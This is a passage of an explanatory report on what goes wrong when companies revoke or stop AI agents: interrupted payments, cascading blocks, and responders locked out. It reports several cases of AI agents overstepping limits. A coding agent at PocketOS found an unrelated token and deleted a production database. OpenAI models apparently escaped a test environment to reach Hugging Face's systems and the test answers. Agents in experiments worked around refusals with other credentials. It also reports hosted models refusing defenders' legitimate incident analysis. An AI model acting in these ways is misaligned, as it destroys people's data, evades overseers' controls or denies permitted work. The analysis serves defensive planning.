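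The software that runs the agent can also be slow to stop. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks for building agents. In all six, at least one kind of action could still take effect after the framework had reported that the run was cancelled. For example, a tool that had already started sending a payment might still finish sending it. The tests used minimal programs designed to expose the fault and did not measure how often it happens in ordinary use. Khan proposes a remedy similar to Zhu and Wang's, a separate gate outside the framework that every action has to pass through.

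### Stopped halfway

A revocation that takes effect immediately may interrupt the agent between two steps that belong together. Suppose the payment agent reserves an invoice so that no other agent can pay it, sends the transfer to the bank, and then marks the invoice as paid. If the company cancels the agent's token for the finance database just after the transfer, the money has gone but the database still lists the invoice as unpaid.

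When the agent restarts, it may pay the supplier a second time. Khan found that two of the five frameworks tested for this repeated an action when a paused run resumed, because they reran the interrupted step from the beginning. The other three kept a record of completed work and did not repeat it. A common safeguard is to attach a unique reference to each payment so that the bank can reject a duplicate, but this works only if the restarted agent uses the same reference.

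The reservation on the invoice is also a problem. Without a time limit, it keeps the invoice locked until someone notices, and the supplier goes unpaid. If it expires after ten minutes, another agent may pick up the invoice while the bank is still processing the original transfer.

The agent may also lose its working state, meaning its plan and whatever it has learned during the task. The payment agent might have discovered that two invoices were duplicates but not yet recorded it anywhere. Saving this state regularly would help the company resume the work and help investigators. Google Cloud advises customers to remove a compromised agent identity by deleting the running copy of the agent, and separately tells them to back up the logs. A company should do the backup first. Similarly, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends isolating suspect material and recording where it came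 from before deleting it.

If the orchestration layer gives the unfinished task to another agent, the new agent may not be able to tell why the old one stopped. A crash, a false alarm and a confirmed fraud can all leave the same record of an approved but unpaid invoice. The replacement might then complete the transfer that the security tool had blocked. To prevent this, the company could have the security tool attach a reason to the task and hold the task until someone releases it. Staff can be confused too. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* warns that disabling agents' identities may cause some features to fail quietly and send more people to the helpdesk. It adds that teams may respond by building agents under generic software identities, which are harder to monitor.

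Stopping an agent can cause another program to act. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a program that begins a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from an agent. Engineers use this design for legitimate purposes, such as switching to a backup, but an attacker could build malware that reacts to a revocation in the same way. The paper recommends disabling the trigger before stopping the agent and, if the service has to keep running, having a trusted replacement take over first.

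That advice is for test environments, where the operators know what they have connected and have time to prepare. During a live theft, an orderly shutdown gives the thief extra minutes. The invoice company could cancel the payment token immediately and shut down the rest of the agent's work more slowly, but only if it knows in advance which token authorizes payments.

### What the company can undo

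Reversing a revocation takes time. Microsoft says that when an administrator disables and then re-enables a user's account, SharePoint Online and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise the change, and Exchange Online takes 35 to 40. An agent working under an employee's account could face the same wait after a false alarm. Deleting is riskier than disabling. In Entra, several agents can share a blueprint, a template from which the company creates their identities. Deleting the blueprint also deletes those identities, and Microsoft says the company has 30 days to reverse the deletion.

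Reversing what an agent did is usually harder than revoking its access. A company can roll back only what it controls and has saved copies of. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* lists what a rollback should cover, including the agent's memory and summaries made from it, learned skills, permissions, saved plans, shared files and anything the agent sent outside. If the company restores the agent's memory but overlooks a saved plan, the agent may make the same mistake again.

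A company can only compensate for payments and emails that have already gone out, for example by asking the bank to return the money or by sending a correction.

Few developers explain publicly how their agents would recover. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reviewed 63 public documents and other materials about agents and found a clear account of recovery or rollback in only two, with partial coverage in another 38. These counts are better evidence of what developers document than of what their systems can do, because some systems may have unpublished recovery measures.

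Recovery times varied widely in two incidents in 2025. In July, Replit's coding agent deleted entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's production database (the live data that a business runs on) when nobody was supposed to change the software. Lemkin restored the data manually within a couple of hours, according to The Stack. Later that year, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted and rebuilt a production environment, causing a 13-hour outage of a cost-reporting service in China. Amazon attributed this to user error and access controls that gave the agent too much freedom.

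### PocketOS, April 2026

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The trouble began when a credential did not work. An agent encounters the same problem after a revocation, though no security tool had acted against this one.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. To do this, it looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, without realising that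 it also allowed data to be deleted.

The agent deleted the volume in nine seconds with a single request. The volume contained the production database, and Railway kept the volume's ordinary backups in the same place, so the agent deleted those too. The most recent backup Crane could recover was three months old.

On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane restored the old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers had no account in the restored database, but the payment system was still billing them.

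Railway later recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab's account for the company, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, though the deletion had made them look unavailable. Volumes deleted through Railway's website could already be restored within 48 hours, but deletions through its API, which the agent used, took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour period to API deletions (Railway, 2026).

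Another Railway customer had already lost a volume on 13 April. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee explained that deletions through the API were permanent and had no grace period.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's permissions could have been limited. Crane says Railway offered no way to do this. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating one did not make the choice clear. Either way, a token that PocketOS needed only for web domains could delete its production data.

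Crane also asked the agent for an explanation. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and listed the safety rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands that the user had not requested. A model writes such an explanation after the event, so it may not reflect what led to the deletion. The sequence of actions is better evidence. The agent met an obstacle, found another credential and used it, although its instructions should have stopped it.

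An agent could respond the same way to a deliberate revocation. If a security tool cancels one token but leaves the agent running, the agent may treat the refusal as a fault to work around. In *Optional Traps*, an agent with a legitimate task had the correct key in its instructions but still used the planted credential and lost its access. Not every agent persists for long. In tests by Liu and colleagues, agents that met a refusal made about two further calls per run. One incident and a few small experiments are not enough to establish how common the behaviour is.

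They do suggest that a company should check which other credentials an agent can reach, including any in files on the same machine, before relying on cancelling one. The company should also stop the agent itself. Blocking the agent's access to the model, as CrowdStrike's switch does, would prevent it from planning a way around the refusal, though any jobs it had already queued could still run.

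## How does one response spread to other agents and systems?

A response aimed at one agent can also stop agents that share its credential or depend on its work. A second security tool may flag the response's side effects as an attack and respond as well. If a faulty rule or risk score goes out to every machine at once, it may affect every agent within minutes. When one response causes further failures or automated responses elsewhere, engineers call it a cascade. Two of the best-documented examples date from 2025, one involving people's accounts at Microsoft and the other involving web traffic at the network company Cloudflare.

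### One credential, many agents

Suppose the invoice company saved work by giving all its agents one service account (a login for software rather than a person) for the finance database. On Tuesday evening, the payment agent's forty transfers trigger a playbook that disables this account. The intake agent can no longer look up suppliers or the matching agent read purchase orders, and the month-end sub-agents stop too, although only the payment agent did anything suspicious.

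The risk rises quickly with the number of agents on the credential. If 200 agents share one, and each has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm on a given day, the chance that the company loses the whole group that day is

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%

assuming that the alarms are independent. With separate identities, a false alarm stops one agent, and the company would have one such alarm a day on average. More generally, if a company has N agents, puts k of them on each credential, and each agent has a daily false alarm probability of q, the average number of agents it loses per day is

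N(1 − (1 − q)^k)

For 200 agents and a 0.5% false alarm rate, this gives:

| Agents per credential | Daily chance of losing a given credential | Average number of agents stopped per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 1 |
| 10 | 4.9% | 10 |
| 50 | 22% | 44 |
| 200 | 63% | 127 |

The 63% would be lower if alarms clustered, as they might after a model update. In the extreme case, if the detector flagged either all 200 agents or none on any given day, the company would lose the whole fleet on 0.5% of days, whether or not the agents shared a credential. Separate identities therefore don't protect against an error that affects every agent, though they do protect against scattered errors.

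Sharing keys also makes a correct response more disruptive. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns that attackers can steal keys that organisations share across several agents. The organisation may then be unable to tell the thief's requests from those of its own agents, so it has to cancel the key and stop all of them.

Shared service accounts are common. In a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals, 43% said their organisations used them for agents, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). The most common way to contain an agent, at 49%, was to disable its identity or revoke its tokens, which does the most collateral damage when agents share an account. Aembit, which sells identity software for agents, paid for the survey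 and helped write the questions. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) gives a lower figure of 21% for shared credentials or service accounts with broad permissions. The surveys asked different questions, so the gap between their figures is weak evidence about the true rate.

Agents with separate identities may still share a single point of failure. In Microsoft's Entra, each agent has its own identity but logs in with credentials held on a blueprint it shares with other agents. According to Microsoft, disabling the blueprint therefore prevents all of its agents from logging in. If an administrator deletes the blueprint instead, a background task removes the agents' identities hours or days later. Microsoft says that restoring the blueprint's entry in the company's directory before then avoids any loss, but that afterwards the administrator has to restore each identity individually. Entra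 also lets an administrator block every agent in the company with one policy. Microsoft recommends running such a policy first in report-only mode, which shows what it would block without blocking anything.

The model provider may also treat a company's agents as one customer. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes automated safeguards on models that OpenAI rates as high-risk for hacking. If a customer's traffic looks suspicious enough, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access for the whole organisation. If the customer has attached a separate identifier to each of its users, OpenAI may instead cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate security work. An invoice company has little reason to use these models, but a company whose agents test its own defences might, and one flagged agent could then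 cause all the others to lose access.

Narrower blocks can be harder to undo. Under its safeguards on dangerous biology and chemistry, OpenAI completely blocks an identifier after a clear violation and says it cannot currently unblock identifiers.

### Agents that wait for the stopped one

Separate credentials do not keep a response from spreading when agents need each other's work. If the platform stops only the payment agent, the matching agent soon has a queue of approved invoices and no reply about any of them. Depending on its instructions, it may wait, ask again or create a sub-agent to find out what is wrong.

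The damage depends on which agent stops. *PublicAgent* (2025) describes a system of specialised agents that answer questions using public data. When the researchers removed the agent that finds the data or the one that analyses it, the system produced no meaningful output. Removing the agent that interprets the question or the one that writes the report only made the answers worse. The invoice company could run a similar test on a copy of its system before automating any response. Stopping the payment agent would halt every payment, whereas stopping an agent that drafts the monthly summary would hardly matter.

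Retries can turn one stoppage into an overload. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in systems that use several model providers, describes a failure in which a provider goes down briefly and many agents retry at the same fixed interval. Their requests arrive together, exceed the provider's limit and fail, which prevents the provider from recovering. The catalogue includes a simulation of 100 simultaneous switches to a provider that accepts 15 requests a minute. If 100 agents each retried once a second, that provider would receive 6,000 requests a minute, 400 times its limit. Even if the agents sent only one request each, perfectly spaced, the provider would take nearly seven minutes to accept all 100.

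The recommended remedy is for each agent to wait longer after every failure, with some randomness so that the agents do not all retry at the same time, and for a circuit breaker to suspend requests from all of them while the provider is failing. A revocation could cause the same flood of requests as an outage, because agents waiting for a reply often cannot tell a blocked service from a broken one.

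A shutdown by a model provider would affect many companies at once. In *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, McEachran (2026) urges companies to plan for this possibility, given the Kill Switch Act and similar bills before the US Congress. If thousands of companies follow the obvious plan and switch to another provider's model in the same minute, that provider faces a much larger version of the flood in the simulation.

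When agents retry payment requests, they can also cause duplicate payments. An agent's model writes the request anew each time, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out, so a payment reference derived from the first request may not match one derived from the second. The matching agent might first ask for $4,200 to settle invoice 881 and later ask for payment of the supplier's overdue balance. If the reference depends on the wording, the company pays twice. Ordinary software could prevent this by deriving the reference from the invoice number, which the model cannot rephrase.

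The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical cascade in which a small flaw in the orchestration layer makes agents repeatedly revise their plans and pass vague subtasks to each other. Their tool calls multiply until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false results, which later agents accept as true. A revocation might cause a similar cascade in the invoice fleet if the matching agent received nothing from the payment agent and recorded the invoices as paid. This would be worse than an obvious failure, because staff looking for interrupted payments would not find them.

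The company can pause all of its own agents, but not a supplier's. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, argue that an organisation loses this unilateral control once its agents deal with those of other organisations. If a supplier uses an agent to chase late payments, each unpaid invoice could prompt a stream of messages to the intake agent, adding to the load while the analyst is still investigating. The two companies would have to agree in advance on how one tells the other's agents to wait.

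### When one tool's response triggers another

Many companies run several security tools that look for different signs of trouble. Microsoft Entra, for example, flags an agent as risky when it behaves unusually for that agent. According to Microsoft, the signs include a spike in sign-ins, failed attempts to reach something the agent is not authorised to use, and signing in on behalf of a user whose account is at risk. Customers can set a policy that automatically blocks risky agents.

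An earlier response can produce all of these signs. If the invoice company's SOAR platform removes the payment agent's permission to use the payment service and the agent keeps trying to use it, Entra may record failed access attempts. If the platform ends the agent's sessions, the agent may log in repeatedly. If Entra flags a clerk's account as risky, it may also flag the matching agent that works on the clerk's behalf. A response meant to remove one tool for an hour could leave the agent blocked from everything until an administrator clears the flag.

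Microsoft currently runs these detections offline, after the activity has happened, so a chain reaction within seconds is unlikely. However, the second block may come when staff think they have fixed the problem.

The administrator can clear the flag by confirming the agent as safe, which sets Entra to avoid flagging similar activity, or by dismissing the risk, which still lets Entra flag it. If the company's own response caused the flag, dismissing it is probably better, because a thief using a stolen token could produce the same pattern of failed attempts.

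Tools could also share a record of their responses, so that they treat a burst of failed logins just after a revocation as less suspicious. But an intruder could hide in that burst. Sharing between companies is risky too, because the Shared Signals Framework would carry a mistaken revocation to an outside payment service as efficiently as a correct one.

### The Entra lockouts, April 2025

In April 2025, a security precaution by Microsoft set off false alarms and locked people out of their accounts. Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) quotes the explanation Microsoft's support staff gave customers. On Friday 18 April, Microsoft discovered that its internal logs contained some users' refresh tokens, when they should have held only information about them. It corrected the logging and invalidated the tokens, although it had no indication that anyone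 had misused them.

This should only have required the users to sign in again. But the invalidation, itself a safety measure, also generated alerts in Entra ID Protection, the part of Entra that assesses accounts for risk. The alerts indicated that the users' credentials might have leaked, and Entra then automatically locked accounts at many organisations.

Many administrators initially blamed the lockouts on a faulty check for stolen passwords in MACE Credential Revocation, a new application that Microsoft uses to distribute warnings about leaked credentials. On 21 April, the security training organisation SANS attributed the lockouts to a new Microsoft feature. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025) also blamed the application, while quoting Microsoft's account of the logged tokens.

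The theory was reasonable, because the application had appeared in companies' Entra directories just before the lockouts. In the case Office 365 for IT Pros describes, the application appeared at 05:00:42 UTC on Saturday 19 April. At 05:01 it changed the date from which the account's refresh tokens were valid, which forces a new sign-in.

Microsoft's explanation is better supported. Microsoft could examine its own systems, and a spokesperson confirmed that the company had generated the alerts by mistake, according to TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* (2025). The explanation also fits reports of lockouts among people with unique passwords and people who did not use passwords. But it does not mention the MACE application, which clearly acted on at least one account. Microsoft may have used MACE to invalidate the tokens. Microsoft also dated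 the alerts to Sunday 20 April, a day after the date in the audit log.

Administrators had little reliable information during the lockouts. Microsoft's service health page showed nothing relevant in the Office 365 for IT Pros case, and TechRadar reports that one customer heard the cause was a regional outage. Anyone deciding whether to unlock an account had to use indirect evidence to judge whether the alert was false.

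The Office 365 for IT Pros article reports that its writer noticed the problem when Teams would not sign in, and regained access by resetting the password. An agent usually cannot reset its own password, so it would stay blocked until an administrator cleared the alert. The problem might also go unnoticed for longer. The lockouts happened over a holiday weekend, when many employees were not working, but an agent fleet may run every day. If the invoice company's agents shared a credential, one false alert could stop them all, whereas in the case the article describes it stopped one person.

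Recovery could be easier for agents in one respect, because a script could restore hundreds of them once the administrator is sure that the alerts were false, whereas employees may each have to reset a password. Petri advised administrators to check when Entra had last updated each user's risk before marking the user as safe, so that they did not also unlock an account that someone had really compromised. The same check would matter for agents, especially if a script unlocks them.

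### A faulty rule sent everywhere

Suppose the invoice company's guardrail gives every action a safety score and blocks those that score below 30. The vendor updates the scoring data every few minutes. If a faulty update scores every action zero, the guardrail blocks the intake, matching and payment agents at once, along with the agents of the vendor's other customers. Giving each agent separate credentials does not prevent this, because the guardrail blocks actions without revoking credentials. An attacker who learns how to trip a guardrail shared by several agents could deliberately cause a similar stop.

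Something close to this happened to web traffic on 18 November 2025, when Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, had an outage. One of its services gives each request a bot score, which estimates whether a person or a program sent it, and customers write rules that block requests with suspicious scores. In its post-mortem, Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a file listing the traits its machine learning model uses to calculate the score.

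At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare changed the permissions on a database. The query that builds the file then began to return duplicate entries. These increased the number of traits in the file from the usual 60 or so to more than 200, the limit for the software on Cloudflare's machines. An automated process rebuilt the file every five minutes and sent it to the entire network so that the defences could keep up with attackers' quickly changing methods.

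Websites began to fail at about 11:20. Cloudflare was still updating the database in stages, so each rebuild could produce a good or a bad file, and the network kept recovering and failing again. This pattern looked more like an attack than an internal error. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, also went down by coincidence, and some engineers suspected an attack on both.

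The effect on customers depended on which version of Cloudflare's proxy (the software that handles their traffic) they used. The newer version returned error pages. The older version kept working but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who used the score to block bots turned away large numbers of legitimate visitors. Customers on the older version who did not use the score noticed nothing.

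Those zero scores are the closest parallel to a faulty guardrail for agents. The customers' rules worked as written, but the scores they relied on had become meaningless. If the software had reported that no score was available, customers could have decided in advance how to handle that case.

Cloudflare stopped producing new files at 14:24. By 14:30, about three hours after the first errors, reverting to an earlier version had restored most traffic. A later summary from Cloudflare (2025) gives a shorter duration of two hours and ten minutes. The last affected services recovered at 17:06.

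Other automated systems made matters worse. Cloudflare's debugging tools added information to each error, and there were so many errors that this used a lot of processing power and slowed the network. After Cloudflare restored the good file, a backlog of login attempts, combined with retries, overloaded the customer dashboard from 14:40 to 15:30. The same could happen to the invoice company's payment service if every agent resumed its queue at once.

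The outage began with a routine database change rather than a response to a suspected attack, so it is not evidence of how often detectors err. It does show how far one error can spread when a defence updates automatically, and the same applies to any guardrail that a vendor updates this way. A mistaken block may disrupt an agent more than it disrupts a human visitor, who can usually reload the page, because the agent may be halfway through a payment.

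Less than three weeks later, on 5 December, a kill switch caused a second outage. The switch disables traffic rules that cause problems and is unrelated to AI agents. Cloudflare was gradually introducing a change to protect customers against a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a common web technology. An internal test tool was incompatible with the change, so engineers turned it off using the kill switch, which reached every server within seconds. Nobody had applied the switch to that type of rule before, and doing so exposed a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years. Websites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic failed for around 25 minutes (Cloudflare, 2025).

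*Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage*, an engineer's 2025 post on Surfing Complexity, strongly supports kill switches but notes that every reliability feature adds complexity and can create new ways to fail. This gives the invoice company a reason to test a stop command before an emergency on each kind of agent the command covers.

Cloudflare says that by 2026 it had started introducing most configuration changes in stages and reversing them automatically if errors increased. If a new file is unreadable, the software now keeps using the previous one. If there is no previous file, the bot-detection system fails open, letting traffic through without a score. Cloudflare says a repeat of the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before its systems detected it.

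A staged rollout works best against severe faults. Suppose a company with 10,000 agent sessions a day tries a new detection rule on 100 of them. If the rule blocks everything, the company will find out almost immediately. If it raises the false positive rate from 0.5% to 2%, the trial will produce two false alarms on average instead of 0.5, a difference that could easily be chance. At full scale, the new rule would stop 150 more healthy agents a day. A longer trial would make the difference clearer but leave most of the fleet without the new rule for longer, which is a serious drawback if attackers are already using the method it detects. A limit on how many agents a tool may stop would help with a severe fault, but a mild one might never reach it.

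To prevent outages like these, Cloudflare had been replacing risky manual procedures with automated ones, including the removal of customers' internet addresses from its service. The change that automated this removal caused another outage on 20 February 2026 (Cloudflare, 2026).

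## Can the response lock out the people who must fix the problem?

A mistaken response lasts until someone reverses it, and that person may need something the response has cut off. Security staff usually sign in through the same identity system as everyone else. They may also use the same model provider as the company's agents, or give part of the repair work to agents. If the response disables one of these, it can cause a lockout, in which legitimate users or responders lose access they need, including the access to undo the response.

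### How a lockout becomes hard to undo

Suppose the invoice company's security tool detects what appears to be a thief using a clerk's stolen login to direct the payment agent. The tool disables the agent and the clerk's account. The on-call analyst then signs in from home to investigate, and the tool disables that account too, because a login from an unfamiliar address during an incident looks suspicious. Only an administrator can re-enable the three accounts, and the analyst was the administrator on duty. Another administrator could do it, unless a false signal has blocked many accounts at once, as in the Entra lockouts of April 2025.

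The company has even less control if its model provider suspends it. This stops the payment agent and any agent the security team uses to read logs, and only the provider can lift the suspension.

A command that stops every agent would also stop the repair agent that the company might use to issue new tokens after a false alarm. If the company exempts the repair agent, an attacker who hijacks it controls the one agent that the command cannot stop.

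Extra routes back help only if they do not all depend on the same system. Suppose the company has n ways to restore access. Each fails for reasons of its own with probability a, and all of them rely on one identity system, which is unavailable with probability c. The chance that none of them works is

c + (1 − c)aⁿ

Suppose that during normal operation, each access route independently fails 5% of the time (a) and the identity system they share fails 1% of the time (c). With these invented figures, two routes both fail 1.25% of the time, and adding a third only reduces this to 1.01%. If the two routes used separate identity systems, each as unreliable as the first, they would both fail about 0.35% of the time. Once a response has cut staff off from the shared identity system, c is close to 1, and more routes through it barely help.

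### Google's Antigravity restrictions

An appeal can also lead back to the system that made the decision. In February 2026, paying subscribers to Antigravity, Google's service for building software with AI agents, complained that they had lost access after running OpenClaw, an outside agent, through it. One posted *Please stop banning paid Antigravity subscribers for using OpenClaw (Error 403)* on Google's developer forum. Error 403 means a server refused a request.

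According to the post, Google gave no warning, its terms did not clearly forbid such software, and customers who appealed received slow, automated rejections. Another user replied that they had lost access after using OpenCode and had never tried OpenClaw. That user guessed that Google was enforcing Anthropic's terms, because Antigravity also offers Claude models.

These posts are evidence of what customers experienced, but neither writer could see which rule or signal led to the ban. The first writer also claimed that Anthropic does not ban subscribers for using OpenClaw, although Anthropic had blocked similar software in January and banned some customers by mistake.

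The post proposes that Google slow down heavy users instead of banning them. Antigravity already had weekly and five-hour usage limits, so this would have been easy if the problem was heavy use. A temporary limit also ends without an appeal. But if Google objected to the outside software itself, slowing users down would not have solved the problem.

An automated appeal that applies the same rule to the same data will normally reach the same answer. To be useful, it needs new evidence, such as the customer's explanation, or a reviewer who judges the case differently.

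### Hugging Face, July 2026

The clearest public example of security staff losing an AI tool during an incident comes from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the test answers.

Hugging Face's later report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), gives a fuller account. According to its summary, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the models took about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the models accessed was five datasets that seemed related to the test.

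According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), the company used AI agents to investigate the intrusion. The agents went through a log of more than 17,000 events to find out which credentials the intruder had touched and to separate real damage from decoys. The team first sent this material to hosted models, which run on their providers' computers. The requests contained real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' guardrails blocked them.

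The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without going through a provider. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which kept the attacker's data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company. Hugging Face says that analysis with AI took hours instead of the usual days.

The disclosure did not name the hosted models. Forlini (2026), in the Fortune article *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identified them from the later report as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". The wording suggests that the models did not refuse every request.

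Hugging Face's disclosure gives no figure for the time lost to these refusals. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that defenders in the middle of an incident cannot have tools that refuse to examine malicious code, and cannot have their accounts flagged. The disclosure mentions blocked requests but no flagged account. Delangue also has a commercial interest, since Hugging Face's business depends on open models.

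The refusals probably slowed the investigation more than they slowed the effort to stop the intruder. In the summary that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face says it retrieved some of the logs while it was stopping the intrusion, so it could not have analysed those earlier. A slow investigation can still do harm, because until a company knows which credentials an intruder holds, it has to either replace every credential, which interrupts a lot of legitimate work, or risk leaving a stolen one active. Hugging Face replaced the credentials it knew to be affected and then began replacing others as a precaution.

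Hugging Face did acknowledge a delay with a different cause. Its AI monitoring connected the warning signs but did not raise the alert's severity or wake the on-call team, according to *When the Defenders Got Locked Out*, an Onyx Digital Intelligence article drafted with Anthropic's Claude. Hugging Face says a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Unlike most of the evidence on lockouts, this case involves AI models directly, but the lockout was only partial. The guardrails were permanent and not a response to the intrusion. Hugging Face lost one tool but does not report losing access to its own systems. It was also unusually well placed to replace the tool, because hosting open models is its business. The invoice company would probably have needed days to find suitable hardware and learn how to run the model.

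### Why providers block defenders

A guardrail that judges only the text of a request has little evidence for telling a responder from an attacker. Both may paste in the same exploit code and ask what it does. The responder wants to find out what an intruder took, while the attacker wants to find out why the code failed, and either can claim to be a responder.

Providers also face consequences if their guardrails are too weak. According to Forlini, the US government used export controls to block Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, after reports that someone had got around Fable's guardrails on hacking tasks. A month later, David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI lead, used the Hugging Face case to argue that guardrails had harmed defenders.

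The June order shows how suddenly a hosted model can become unavailable, although no security tool was involved. Willison (2026) sent Fable 5 a short test message about once a minute that evening. One succeeded just before 6:58 pm Pacific time, and the next, a minute later, returned an error. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, according to a notice that Willison (2026) reproduces from the instructions for a later Claude model. A security team that relied on Fable would have been without it for 19 days, and the attack on Hugging Face began eight days after access was restored.

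Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. How much those measures achieve depends partly on what attackers can get elsewhere. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) reports that the security vendor ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose own labels describe them as free of guardrails, with 22 million downloads in 30 days. ThreatDown has products to sell, and a download count does not measure how capable the models are. Guardrails on hosted models mainly hinder defenders if the unguarded models are nearly as good at hacking, but they still deny attackers something valuable if the hosted models are much better.

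In *The Defender’s Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, says the company began releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders to give them an advantage over attackers. He adds that other companies have since released open-weight models with such capabilities, which presumably reduces that advantage.

Anthropic has also made its filters less strict. According to MINT Research (2026), it expected the filters on Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, to intervene 85% less often than those on Fable 5. MINT Research points out that this figure measures how often the filters intervene. They could intervene less because they make fewer mistakes or because they miss more harmful requests. When they flag a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, can handle it instead, and its weaker answer may be much better for a responder than a refusal.

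### Verified access for defenders

Providers can also check who is asking. OpenAI introduced a program in February with automated identity checks for individuals, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. The program later added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse legitimate security work less often. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* says that the program should make defenders' work easier but that verified users must still follow the company's usage policies. Given this program, Diana Kelley, chief information security officer at the vendor Noma Security, went too far in July when she argued, according to SecureWorld, that no leading provider offered a verified route for incident responders.

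Anthropic was also verifying researchers before the July incident. AppSec Santa (2026) describes one researcher whose work Anthropic blocked in the morning and whose application it approved about three hours later. That is encouraging, but it is only one case. After the incident, OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its own program, according to SecureWorld.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) now sets out three levels of access. The lowest, Defense Access, covers incident response and malware analysis, and organisations and individuals can apply. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. An earlier version of the page gave a target of seven business days for all applications.

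Waiting two days for a decision is still a long time during an attack. The recorded actions in the Hugging Face case spanned about 108 hours and averaged 163 an hour. At that pace, an intruder would carry out about 7,800 more actions while a company waited. The company therefore has to apply for the access before it needs it.

Approval does not guarantee access during an incident either. Anthropic warns that approved users may still be refused or blocked when doing permitted work, and it can narrow or withdraw access if it sees violations of its policies. On most business plans, approval has no effect until an administrator assigns it to the right people or workspaces. Approval also covers only work on the company's own systems, so an outside firm that uses Claude to investigate for clients needs separate approval, which Anthropic aims to give in about a week.

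Red Team Access, a higher level of access for authorised attacks on a company's own defences, allows up to 75 users. On Anthropic's developer platform, if a company exceeds its limit, all of its workspaces lose their verified access until it removes someone. A manager who adds several colleagues during an incident could therefore cut off the whole team. Defense Access has no default limit.

From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer accept API keys, the fixed passwords that programs use to reach a model. Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation instead, in which a program proves its identity through the customer's existing identity system and receives a short-lived credential. This is safer against theft, but it could create a more serious dependency. If a response has disabled the identity system, the security team may also lose the model it was going to use to investigate.

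In a September letter to an applicant, Anthropic (2026) said that customers can use a form to report a suspected false positive and that its team will review the specific block. Human review avoids the circular appeals that the Antigravity subscriber described, but a form is slow for someone in the middle of an attack.

### Emergency accounts

Many companies keep an emergency account, often called a break-glass account, for times when administrators cannot sign in normally. It can restore other people's access, and the company exempts it from the automated policies that could lock it. Staff keep its password or a physical security key offline, for example in a safe. A second account, with its key in another building, protects against a lost key.

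The exemption makes the account dangerous because anyone who steals it faces none of the automatic blocks that protect ordinary accounts, and can use it to undo the company's defences. Agents add to the risk because they can find credentials that people have forgotten, as one did at PocketOS. At Hugging Face, an intruding agent used a credential that gave full administrative rights over every cluster of servers, and controlled two clusters within a second, according to Onyx Digital Intelligence. That credential was not for an emergency account, but an emergency password left in a file could be just as damaging.

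A security key that someone has to touch is better than a password, because a hijacked agent can copy a password but cannot take a key out of a safe or touch it. The company can also limit what the account can do. At the invoice company, the account would need permission to lift a faulty policy and re-enable administrators, but not to pay suppliers or read their bank details.

Every use of the account should alert several people. False alarms are much less of a problem than with agents, because legitimate uses are rare and staff know when they have scheduled a test. The alert should not automatically disable the account, since this would bring back the risk of a lockout. This means a thief can keep using the account until someone responds to the alert.

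An exemption from automated policies also does not help if the identity system is down or the response has disconnected the analyst's laptop from the network. For those cases, the company needs a separate computer and a local login to its most important systems, including the gateway that controls its agents. It also needs printed staff phone numbers, because the staff directory may depend on the same identity system.

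### Testing the way back

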